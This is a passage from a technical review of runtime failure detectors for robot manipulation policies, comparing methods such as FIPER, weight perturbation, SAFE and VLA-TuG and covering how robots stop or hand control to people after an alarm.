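The main drawback of the video check is delay. Sentinel ran it only twice per rollout, and GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. When the policy failed to close the box but its actions stayed consistent, the video check raised an alarm about 22 seconds into the rollout on average, compared with 9 seconds for STAC. Agia and colleagues argue that this delay is acceptable because a robot that stalls or drifts rarely needs to be stopped at once, while STAC handles the erratic movements that could cause a collision. But an arm that moves smoothly and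 consistently can still knock a glass off the table, so the argument doesn't cover every case.

A vision-language model can also be confidently wrong. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, studied systems in which such a model chooses among movements that a policy proposes. They warn that its overconfident judgements can make the robot perform worse.

### Measuring how scattered the plans are

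Römer and colleagues designed their 2025 detector, FIPER, to avoid the problem STAC has when an arm is settling on one of several good routes. FIPER samples a batch of plans at a single moment and measures how scattered they are.

Variance, the most familiar measure of spread, works badly here. Suppose the sampled plans pass up to 10 centimetres to either side of a box's centre, and a program divides that 20-centimetre range into ten equal bins:

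| Sampled plans | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Half pass 9 cm to the left, half 9 cm to the right | 81 cm² | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly over all ten bins | 33 cm² | 3.3 bits |

The evenly spread plans include several that run straight into the box, yet their variance is lower. Entropy ranks the two cases correctly because it depends on how many bins the plans occupy, not how far apart those bins are.

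FIPER applies this idea to the planned positions of the robot's hand. Estimating the entropy of a whole chunk at once would take far too many samples, so FIPER calculates it separately for each future step and adds up the results:

action-chunk entropy = H(step 1) + H(step 2) + … + H(last step)

It then sums the score over a short window of recent plans, so that one scattered batch doesn't set off the alarm. This sum also grows much less over time than STAC's running total.

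A safe choice between two routes still has an entropy of 1 bit per step, so FIPER also requires the observation to be unfamiliar, which it measures with random network distillation. Römer and colleagues reason that a policy can often cope with a new tablecloth, and that its plans may scatter briefly in a familiar scene when several options are good. They expect a failure when an unfamiliar observation and scattered plans occur together.

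They tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. The figures below are balanced accuracies, except for the last column, which gives FIPER's average alarm time as a share of the maximum rollout length:

| Task | STAC | logpZO | Action-chunk entropy alone | FIPER | FIPER's alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 32% |
| Stacking blocks | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 28% |
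| PushT | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 27% |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 30% |

Requiring an unfamiliar observation made a large difference only for the chair. On the three simulated tasks, action-chunk entropy did about as well without this requirement. The PushT result means little, since the clock that Li and colleagues tested there scored 0.97 without any sensor data.

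The way the two scores combine matters more than the averages suggest, and so does the threshold. FIPER's best results come from a threshold that Römer and colleagues set separately for each moment, using the scores of successful runs at that moment. Unlike the conformal threshold described earlier, it doesn't limit false alarms over a whole rollout:

| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average alarm time |
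|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, time-varying | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score is high | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Either score is high | Conformal, time-varying | 98% | 82% | 8% |

An alarm triggered by either score is useless with these thresholds, because it goes off during most successful rollouts. Requiring both scores makes FIPER usable, but a developer still has to choose between early alarms with many false positives and later alarms that miss more than a quarter of failures. Even the conformal version gave false alarms on 16% of successful rollouts, above its target of 1% to 10%. The tests included altered conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

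### Changing the weights instead of the noise

*LM-X* (2026) points out that for flow-matching policies, variety among sampled actions is not enough on its own to tell whether the policy has several valid options or its control is unpredictable.

Lee and Har reversed the usual procedure. Repeated sampling keeps the weights fixed and changes the noise from which a plan starts. Their method keeps the noise fixed and changes the weights:

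1. Before a rollout, a program makes four slightly altered versions of the policy by adding small random numbers to some of its weights. These versions stay the same until the rollout ends.
2. At each planning step, the original policy and the four altered versions receive the same observation and start from the same noise.
3. The score is the variance of their five planned movements, averaged over the steps of the chunk and the parts of each action, and then over the last five plans.
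4. The robot carries out the original policy's plan.

At the box, all five versions start from the same noise, so they will usually choose the same side. If the cup is somewhere new, small changes to the weights may send the versions to different places, because the training data never determined where they should go. The two cases can still be confused, since a small change in the weights could switch a borderline noise sample from left to right.

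A large policy has matrices with millions of weights, so Lee and Har build each change from two much narrower matrices of random numbers, A and B:

ΔW = (σ / √d) × A × Bᵀ

Here d is the number of inputs to the weight matrix, and σ controls the size of the change. σ must be large enough for the versions to differ noticeably, but small enough that the altered versions still produce sensible plans.

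Lee and Har tested the method on π0.5 in 6,000 rollouts from 12 parts of LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark that changes objects, positions or backgrounds. They also tested it on a real arm that had learned to pick up a green cup and now had to pick up a black one. These are the AUROC values:

| Detector | Average over LIBERO-PRO | Hardest position change | Black cup, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 0.866 | 0.640 | 0.862 |
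| Action-chunk entropy | 0.843 | 0.428 | 0.716 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.814 | 0.484 | 0.803 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.604 | 0.948 |
| Clustering | 0.625 | 0.369 | 0.822 |

Weight perturbation beat repeated sampling in all 12 parts, which is good evidence that changing the weights adds information. Its lead over action-chunk entropy is less certain, because each method won in six parts and most of the difference between their averages comes from the hardest position change. Without that part, the averages would be 0.886 and 0.880.

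Lee and Har moved the objects in LIBERO-Object, and the policy succeeded in 21% of rollouts. Entropy and repeated sampling both did worse than chance at detecting failures, so plans tended to be less scattered in failed rollouts than in successful ones. This is probably because the policy had memorised where the objects used to be. If the arm always reaches for an object's old position, its sampled plans will agree. Changing the policy's weights reduced that agreement only a little.

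The method did catch one clear case of memorisation elsewhere, in which the arm put the bowl down where the plate used to be. The score crossed the threshold before the arm released the bowl. The movement looked as confident as a correct one, but it depended on details of the weights.

Random network distillation did best on the real arm. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliar observations and failures are more closely linked when a policy has only one task. All 50 test rollouts used the black cup and 30 succeeded, so the cup's colour alone can't explain the result. Unfamiliar images during the failures, such as a cup lying on its side, may have helped the method detect them.

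Lee and Har used failed rollouts to choose σ, although they call their method training-free and it needs no failures to set its alarm threshold. They picked the value that best separated failures from successes, which on the real arm took 10 failed and 20 successful rollouts with the green cup. AUROC fell from 0.750 at a σ of 0.1 to 0.400 at 0.3. The best value for the same type of policy in simulation was 0.6, so a developer can't simply copy a setting from one robot to another.

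### Training a second copy

A trained copy of the policy does not need σ. Training a large policy from scratch several times would cost too much, so Römer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one pretrained policy twice on the same data, in a different random order each time. This produced two slightly different copies.

Their score compares how the copies turn noise into a movement. At each stage of this process, a flow-matching policy computes a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the half-formed movement should change. The score gives both copies the same half-formed movement and compares their velocities:

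disagreement = average over stages of [s / (1 − s)] × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

The stage s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished movement. The factor s / (1 − s) is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at s = 0.9, so differences late in the process count most. Römer and colleagues derived this factor from a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

When both copies start from the same partly generated movement, which already heads toward one side of the box, they should adjust it in the same direction. Comparing finished movements would be simpler, but one copy might go left around the box and the other right, even if both were equally likely to take either route.

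The score averaged 72% balanced accuracy across three real tasks, PushT and an altered version of LIBERO. The best alternative, logpZO, reached 64%. Action-chunk entropy averaged 61%, although it had reached 74% in the 2025 tests. The earlier tests used policies trained for one task each, while most of the later ones used general-purpose policies, so a score that works on one kind of policy may not work on the other.

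Römer and colleagues also measured how much time each version added to every planning step on the real robot:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two copies | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two copies, least computation | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One policy with randomly altered weights, least computation | 0.68 | 29 ms |

The last two rows are the fairest available comparison between training a second copy and altering the weights. The trained copy did only two percentage points better, so a developer who can't train a second copy loses little by altering the weights instead. Lee and Har used a different policy, different tasks and a different way of altering the weights, so their results can't settle how the two methods compare.

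Newer methods are designed to avoid even the extra 29 milliseconds. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a failure score that adds no delay. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) derives uncertainty from the shape of the velocity field around a single generated plan, with no extra copies or samples. The method uses this uncertainty to set how much of a chunk the robot executes before planning again, which could shorten the time a robot moves without checking its cameras.

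### Mistakes that every copy shares

Disagreement can reveal a failure only if the factor that the detector varies affects the movement. It works well when an arm keeps switching between two routes, or when a cup stands in a gap between training positions and different networks predict different movements.

Checking whether policies disagree works badly when the mistake comes from the training data. In the test by Xing and colleagues, three policies picked up a can of Coke instead of a spoon, so an ensemble of them would have agreed on the can. The two copies in the 2026 study have even more in common, since they share their pretraining and demonstrations.

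The stalls in Cowling's experiments are similar. Each new plan to hold still is consistent with the last one, and other networks trained on the same opening pauses are likely to hold still too.

The copies can also agree for good reason just before the robot fails. Römer and colleagues point out that some scenes look simple but are difficult because of how objects behave on contact. If a cup is greasy, every copy may plan the same sensible grasp, and the cup will still slip. After the slip, disagreement rises only if the new images lead the copies to plan different movements.

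A video check doesn't depend on the policy's plans. It could use the instruction to detect that the arm is holding a can instead of a spoon, and the elapsed time to detect that the arm hasn't moved. But it can report these mistakes only once they show up in the images, and by then the robot may already have dropped the greasy cup.

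## Predicting failure from past failures

Copies of a policy may all plan the same grasp for a greasy cup. But if the robot has dropped greasy cups before, a detector can learn what those attempts looked like before the cup fell. To learn this, it needs rollouts of the policy that someone has labelled as successes or failures.

The labels also supply the definition of success that demonstrations lack, such as the shop's rule about cup handles.

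### A value function for opening doors

Gokmen and colleagues worked with a wheeled robot that had to turn a door handle, push the door open and drive through. It could fail by missing the handle, gripping it too close to the pivot or hitting the door frame. They had about 2,900 demonstrations, all successful, and about 9,000 rollouts from more than 100 earlier cloned policies. People labelled each rollout as a success or a failure.

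Every frame of a labelled rollout then receives a target value, called a discounted return:

G = γ^Δ × r

Here r is 1 if the rollout succeeded and −1 if it failed, and Δ is the distance from the frame to the end of the rollout. γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes the outcome count less in earlier frames. If γ is 0.98, for illustration, and Δ counts frames at ten a second, the targets are:

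| Time before the end | Rollout succeeded | Rollout failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.82 | −0.82 |
| 5 seconds | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| 10 seconds | 0.13 | −0.13 |

The network learns roughly the average target for frames that look alike. Suppose the robot's elbow was near the door frame five seconds before the end of four rollouts, three of which failed. The target is 0.36 for the success and −0.36 for each failure, so the network learns a value of about (0.36 − 3 × 0.36) / 4 = −0.18 for that situation.

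The robot stops and asks for help when the value stays low for long enough. The best setting was a value of −0.15 or less for 20 frames in a row, or two seconds. Cutting the wait to half a second made the results only slightly worse.

The value function and the policy share an image-processing network. The cloning loss applies only to the demonstrations, so the failed rollouts help train the shared network without teaching the policy to repeat the failures.

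On more than 2,000 held-out rollouts, the detector had a precision of 86% and a detection rate of 81%. A simpler classifier, trained with a single label for all frames of a rollout, had a precision of 73% and a detection rate of 74%. Its labels marked the first seconds of a failed attempt as failure, even if the robot was still driving normally towards the door.

The best version measured Δ by how much the camera image changed. Measuring Δ in time reduced precision to 82%, possibly because a stationary robot produces nearly identical images that must be assigned different values.

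### What the 86% precision means

Gokmen and colleagues also state that their policy succeeded 85% of the time and that the detector gave false alarms on 14% of successful rollouts. These figures are inconsistent with a precision of 86%. At those rates, 1,000 rollouts would produce alarms on about 122 of the 150 failures and 119 of the 850 successes, so only 51% of alarms would be correct.

The 14% is probably the share of alarms that were false, which is what remains after a precision of 86%. The reported accuracy of 89% makes it possible to work out the other rates. Per 1,000 test rollouts, the results must have been roughly:

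| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rollouts | 277 | 65 | 342 |
| Successful rollouts | 45 | 613 | 658 |

This gives a false-alarm rate of about 7%. It also means that about a third of the test rollouts failed, which is plausible because they came from the many earlier policies, not the one that succeeded 85% of the time. With that better policy, if the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about two-thirds of alarms would be real.

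Even these rates may be slightly optimistic, because Gokmen and colleagues appear to have chosen the alarm settings on the same rollouts they used for testing.

Learning from earlier policies also means that if the new policy is better than the old ones, its predicted values will be too low and the robot will ask for help too often. Gokmen and colleagues assume that each policy improves on the last. If retraining instead made the robot worse at some kind of handle, the values for those handles would be too high and the alarm could miss failures.

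### Imagined futures and human takeovers

A value function judges the present situation from how similar ones ended. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, instead predict what the robot will do next and judge the predicted states. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A learned model predicts how the policy's internal summary of the scene will change after an action.
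2. The policy runs inside this model to produce 200 possible futures, each ten steps long.
3. A classifier estimates whether the imagined states look like failures, and the monitor averages the results.
4. The robot calls a person if at least 5 of the last 10 states were judged to be failures.

A separate check calls a person when the predicted states are unlike the demonstrations.

In the first round of use, a person watches the robot the whole time and takes over when it seems to be in trouble. The moments just before each takeover become the classifier's examples of failure, so it doesn't need recordings of broken cups.

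By the third round, the robot and its human helper together succeeded in 92.5% of rollouts when packing coffee pods and 82.9% when assembling gears. With ThriftyDAgger, an earlier system for requesting help, the figures were 57.5% and 70%. These results include the person's corrections, so they don't measure the alarm alone.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared the moments the monitor flagged with those at which a person saw a risk. Of all the moments flagged by either, both flagged between 21% and 32%. None of the other methods exceeded 20%, but the monitor and the person still disagreed about most of the flagged moments.

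Takeovers are also imperfect labels. Gokmen and colleagues note that people sometimes interrupt a rollout that would have succeeded, because the robot's movements look strange, and sometimes react too late. Liu and colleagues had only one person for each task, so their monitor may have learned how cautious that person was.

### Reading a policy's internal values

A detector for a VLA has to work on tasks for which nobody has collected failures. *SAFE* tries to do this with one small network trained on successful and failed rollouts of several tasks. The network reads the values in the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA turns them into actions.

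The simplest version of the detector outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step and adds these numbers up over the rollout. Training raises the total for failed rollouts and lowers it for successful ones, and requires only the final outcome of each rollout, not when the failure began. The network has two layers, trains in under a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each step.

The idea came from a plot of π0-FAST's internal values on LIBERO-10. The plotting method places similar values close together and uses no outcome labels. Values from failing rollouts gathered in one region, even when the rollouts came from different tasks. In one example, the rollout's values stayed outside this "failure zone" until the robot dropped a pot.

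The failure zone could largely represent an arm in a strange position rather than a general concept of failure. When π0-FAST failed on these tasks, its actions usually became unstable and the arm moved into odd positions outside the camera's view. OpenVLA's failures instead formed many small clusters, usually where the arm had frozen or was shaking. On a real arm with more varied tasks, the plot did not clearly separate failures from successes.

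The detector still generalised to some extent. These are the AUROC values on unseen tasks, compared with the distance-based method that had the best average:

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE | Distance-based method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Reproduction of π0, SimplerEnv | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.780 | 0.739 |

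The distance-based method also uses outcome labels, since it checks whether the current internal values are closer to those stored from failed or successful rollouts. Comparing it with the trained network therefore shows only what the network adds to the labels. Most of the network's lead comes from SimplerEnv, where each test had only one unseen task per robot. Without that benchmark, the average lead would be less than one percentage point.

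On the real arm, AUROC was 0.87 on seen tasks but only 0.64 on unseen ones. Evidently, much of what a detector learns can be specific to the tasks it has labels for.

### Where the information about failure comes from

A detector can also score well by recognising difficult tasks. On LIBERO-10 with π0-FAST, the detector in *SAFE* flagged 40% of the failures after the first timestep. By then it had little information beyond the starting scene, the instruction and the first planned movement. Such a warning could stop a robot from attempting a task it is likely to fail, but it doesn't show that the detector can recognise a mistake.

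*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) tests for this by comparing rollouts of the same task at the same timestep, so that neither the task nor the elapsed time can distinguish success from failure. A simple readout of the VLAs' internal values still predicted the outcome, so those values contain information about how an individual attempt is going.

In the same study, representations from general vision-language models and image-processing networks also predicted outcomes, so some of the predictive information is probably just a description of the scene. A network that represents where objects are will represent a cup on the floor differently from a cup on the shelf, whether or not it has learned to control a robot.

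This explains how a policy can contain information about failure without being able to report it. Its internal values may encode which way a cup's handle faces, but they don't indicate which direction counts as a failure. The shop's labels do, and a small network can use them to learn which internal values go with failure.

### Training each prediction on the next

*SAFE* labels every moment of a failed rollout as a failure, which causes the same problem as in the door-opening classifier. Suppose the arm reaches for a cup normally, knocks it and then drops it. A detector trained on these labels learns to output "failure" for the normal reach too, although the same reach often leads to success.

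Francis-Meretzki and colleagues address this with temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train value functions in reinforcement learning. Their network outputs a probability of success f(t) at each step t, and training minimises:

loss = Σ (f(t) − f(t + 1))² + (f(T) − y)²

The sum covers every step before the last one, T. The outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training compares only the last prediction directly with the outcome. It compares each earlier prediction with the one that follows it, which it temporarily treats as fixed.

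Suppose the network predicts a 0.9 chance of success during the reach and 0.5 after the arm knocks the cup. If the rollout then fails, ordinary training pulls both predictions towards 0, while temporal-difference training pulls the 0.9 only towards 0.5. Over many rollouts, outcomes still influence the early predictions, but through the predictions for the situations that usually come in between. A single unlucky rollout therefore has less effect on the prediction for an ordinary reach.

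Francis-Meretzki and colleagues judge the predictions by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the rollout succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. They prove that the best predictor under this score is the policy's value function, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

They trained one version of the *SAFE* network with both methods and tested it on unseen tasks. A lower Brier score is better, while a higher AUROC is better:

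| Policy and benchmark | Brier score, ordinary training | Brier score, temporal-difference | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, temporal-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
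| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The probabilities became more accurate in five of the six tests, but the ranking of failures above successes improved clearly in only two. The Franka arm results show why both measures matter. Exactly half of those rollouts succeeded, so a detector that always predicted 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. The ordinary network had a worse score than that, even though its AUROC was slightly above chance.

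Accurate probabilities are useful when some failures are worse than others. An operator might accept a 20% chance of dropping a plastic cup but not a glass one. That choice is sound only if about one in five rollouts with a predicted 20% chance of failure actually fail.

### Learning from the time before a failure

None of these training methods requires anyone to mark when a failure began. Podolinsky and colleagues did use onset times to train their detector, VLA-TuG, another small network that reads a VLA's internal values. They discarded everything after onset and labelled every earlier step of a failed rollout as a warning. If they had kept the later steps, the network could have scored well in training by recognising a cup already on the floor, which does not help prevent the fall.

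The choice of labels made a large difference on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark with 218 tasks in these tests. When the test tasks required a skill absent from training, the early-detection score was 39.0 with the pre-failure labels and 21.6 when Podolinsky and colleagues labelled every step of a failed rollout as a warning. The effect was smaller and less consistent on LIBERO-10.

The early-detection score counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes at or before its onset. It averages the share of failures caught over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, since higher rates would be impractical. A perfect detector scores 100. A detector that picked rollouts at random and sounded the alarm as they started would score 20, compared with 50 on an ordinary AUROC.

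| Test | VLA-TuG, seen tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| Real arm, GR00T | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

The SAFE columns show results for the version with a memory of earlier steps. Half of the LIBERO-10 rollouts were run with an obstacle blocking part of the main camera's view, because the policies failed too rarely without it.

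VLA-TuG's largest leads on unseen tasks were on LIBERO-10 with π0.5 and on the new skills in LIBERO-X, but both detectors gave far fewer early warnings there than on seen tasks. On the real arm, a score of 25.8 is only a little better than random alarms, and moving the failure times one second later erases VLA-TuG's small lead.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the time and kind of each failure from videos of the rollouts. This cost about one cent per failed rollout, which makes it practical to label thousands. But the detector can learn Gemini's mistakes, and the test can't reveal them because its labels also come from Gemini. Moving every failure time by one or two seconds did not change VLA-TuG's ranking on LIBERO-X, so small delays in the labels probably don't explain those results.

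### Naming the failure

VLA-TuG also predicts what kind of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. Podolinsky and colleagues gave each kind equal weight when scoring these predictions, after merging the rarest ones. This left seven kinds for LIBERO-X and five for the real arm. These are the results on unseen tasks at the moment of the first alarm:

| Test | Correct kind | Random guess | Correct kind among the top three | Three random guesses |
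|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 26% | 14% | 60% | 43% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 20% | 14% | 56% | 43% |
| Real arm | 22% | 20% | 70% | 60% |

The predictions are somewhat informative, but a robot that always corrected for the most likely kind of failure would usually choose the wrong correction. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest responding to the most dangerous of the three most likely kinds. On unseen tasks in simulation, however, the true kind was not among those three in about 40% of cases.

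### Limiting false alarms and late warnings together

The conformal thresholds described earlier limit false alarms but guarantee nothing about missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues set targets for both: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught by onset. They used a method called Learn-then-Test, which works as follows:

1. The developer collects successful and failed rollouts for calibration and chooses both targets.
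2. A program tries many thresholds. For each one, it calculates how likely results this good would be if the threshold actually missed either target.
3. It accepts a threshold only if that probability is very low for both targets.
4. If several thresholds pass, it picks the one that catches the most calibration failures in time. If none pass, it declines to set a threshold.

The tests give at least a 90% chance that every accepted threshold meets both targets on tasks like those used for calibration. Suppose there are 80 successful calibration runs and the false-alarm target is 20%. An ordinary conformal threshold allows alarms on 15 of those runs. With the settings that Podolinsky and colleagues used, Learn-then-Test allows at most 6, because a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 20% could too easily produce only 7 by luck.

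They repeated the procedure in 14 runs on LIBERO-X with different training data or unseen tasks. For each false-alarm target, they report the highest early-detection target that the method could guarantee in at least half the runs:

| Highest false-alarm rate | Lowest early-detection rate | Runs with a threshold | False-alarm target met on unseen tasks | Early-detection target met on unseen tasks |
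|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On seen tasks, every accepted threshold met both targets. On unseen tasks, the threshold met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of the runs that had one, and the early-detection target in 57 to 90%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover unseen tasks and several runs used the same unseen tasks.

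Learn-then-Test set no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs for every target above 10%. This is useful because a developer can learn before deployment that the detector can't meet the requirements. But leaving out those runs makes the method look better than it is in comparison with conformal thresholds. With a 20% target, conformal thresholds kept false alarms within the limit on unseen tasks in 3 of 14 runs. Learn-then-Test did so in 5 of the 7 runs where it set a threshold, or 5 of all 14.

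Its thresholds also raised fewer alarms. On unseen tasks, they gave false alarms on 16% of successes and caught 37% of failures by the time they began, compared with 37% and 62% for the conformal thresholds. Learn-then-Test gives a developer more control over this trade-off, but it can't strengthen a weak warning signal, and a guarantee of 35% early detection still allows up to 65% of failures to begin without an alarm.

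### Policies trained with a value function

Some newer policies already have a value function because their developers use one to improve the policy. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA on demonstrations, its own rollouts and human corrections. A person labelled each rollout as a success or a failure, and a separate value network learned to predict how many steps remained until success.

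The reward is −1 for each step, 0 at the end of a successful rollout and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. Amin and colleagues then scale the values to run from −1 to 0. If a task can last up to 1,000 steps and the robot is on course to finish in 300, the value is −0.3. It should rise steadily as the robot makes progress and fall when something goes wrong. In the rollouts that Amin and colleagues show, the value drops at visible mistakes.

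These drops help identify which actions to copy. If an action leads to a better result than the value function predicted, training labels it "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy learns from both, with the label as part of its text input. During use, it receives the positive label and produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

On the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding varied laundry, this training roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

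An operator could also run the value function alongside the policy as a failure detector, but the same value can correspond to different risks of failure. If a failure counts as −1, a value of −0.3 could mean certain success in 300 steps, or a 78% chance of success in 100 steps and a 22% chance of failure. The network predicts a probability for each of 201 possible values, so a detector could use the probability of the lowest values to tell these cases apart.

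Amin and colleagues measured success rates and tasks completed per hour, so their results don't show how often a drop in value would catch a failure or cause a false alarm.

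## What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot can do something safer than carrying on. It has four main options:

| Response | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The scene stays safe while the robot is still | The robot or an object can't stop safely |
| Hand over to a person | Someone is free and has time to act | The person is late or busy |
| Return to an earlier state | The robot can still redo the lost step | The damage is permanent |
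| Correct the movement | The robot can tell which movements are safer | The situation is too unfamiliar to judge |

### When stopping is safe

An arm carrying a cup above an empty table can usually just stop. The motors hold the arm still, the cup stays in the gripper, and a person can take several minutes to decide what to do.

A car in motorway traffic can't safely stop suddenly after an alarm. At 65 miles an hour, a car following two seconds behind is only about 58 metres away, so braking hard could cause a collision even if the alarm was false. Pulling over is safer, but it requires a clear view of the road, which sun glare may have blocked.

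In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) train a network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from a person's. The robot stops when the network's score stays low for a set number of steps, and a person decides whether the policy would have failed. That number goes up by one after a false alarm and down by three after a missed failure. They limit the system to tasks with slow movements.

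Ablett and colleagues treat a missed failure as worse than a false alarm because a miss forces a person to react quickly, whereas a false alarm only requires them to let the robot continue. That reasoning doesn't hold for a car, where an unnecessary stop can be dangerous. Waiting for the score to stay low also delays the alarm. In Ablett and colleagues' three simulated tasks, the score had to stay low for about 3 to 5 seconds for an alarm to be right more often than not, and rollouts lasted only 7 or 8 seconds.

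### Handing control to a person

DAgger needs an expert to label the states that a policy reaches. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which reduces this work with a second network, the safety policy, which predicts whether the driving policy's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert takes control.

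The safety policy makes this prediction without consulting the expert, but training it requires expert actions for comparison. It also predicts disagreement with the expert rather than failure. If the expert would pass a box on the left and the policy passes it safely on the right, the difference is large but harmless.

In HG-DAgger, a person takes over when they judge the situation unsafe and returns control afterwards. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a real car weaving between simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger policy did each once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They caution that the test was too small to be conclusive.

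HG-DAgger recorded how much an ensemble of policies disagreed whenever the driver took over, and used the later takeovers to set a warning threshold. In simulation, collisions per metre were 12 times as frequent when the car started above the threshold as when it started below. But HG-DAgger did not use the threshold to call the driver, so someone still had to watch constantly. According to the paper, the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

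### Choosing the moment to ask

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, let the robot request the takeover and adjust the timing based on what the expert does next:

1. A program finds the main patterns in a VLA's internal values during demonstrations. It reads these values where the vision-language model passes them to the part that generates actions.
2. During a rollout, the score measures how much of the current values those patterns can't reproduce. The robot asks for help when the score crosses a threshold set from successful runs.
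3. The expert takes over and finishes the task.
4. If the expert first reverses the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so the threshold falls. If the policy would have made the same movements as the expert, the request probably came too early, so the threshold rises.

When the expert takes over also affects what the policy learns. Suppose a robot can open a drawer but can't grasp an object in a new position. If the expert takes over at the start, much of the new data shows how to open the drawer. If the expert takes over after a failed grasp, the data may not include the approach the policy needed to learn.

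In a simulated drawer task, Zhao and colleagues compared six fixed takeover times, using the same number of expert actions for each. After retraining, the policy succeeded in 42% of rollouts when the expert had taken over immediately and in 78% when the expert had done so at step 80.

They also compared four ways of collecting data across 15 combinations of task and VLA. These are the average success rates after retraining:

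| Source of new data | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete expert demonstrations | 49% |
| Takeovers triggered by a fixed failure rule | 47% |
| Takeovers triggered by Diff-DAgger, an earlier method | 52% |
| TimelyDAgger | 70% |

TimelyDAgger did best in 13 of the 15 combinations. The fixed rule was meant to imitate HG-DAgger, but a program played the expert, so the 47% doesn't measure how well people choose when to intervene. TimelyDAgger also did best at plugging in a real cable, but Zhao and colleagues report selected sequences of 30 trials, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

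### Giving control back

In TimelyDAgger, the expert keeps control until the end of the rollout. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates the return to the policy as well as the handover from it. It stores images and movements from the training data and accepts a new plan only if both the current images and the planned movement resemble stored examples.

While the policy is in control, the system compares its plan only with a window covering the next part of similar recordings. The window can move forward but not back, so repeated failed grasps use it up and trigger a handover, even if each attempt looks normal. When Tang and Zhi lowered an object so that the usual grasp would miss, the system handed over in all 10 rollouts. Without the moving window, it handed over in 3 of 10.

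While the operator is in control, the policy keeps planning in the background. The system compares these plans with all the recordings, because the operator may have completed part of the task. The plans must match the recordings more closely for the policy to regain control than to keep it, so a small change in the score doesn't pass control straight back to the operator.

Tang and Zhi compared this design with two older methods, using 10 ordinary rollouts of opening a box and 10 in which they moved the box by 5 centimetres:

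| Method | Ordinary rollouts interrupted | Timely handovers after the box moved |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
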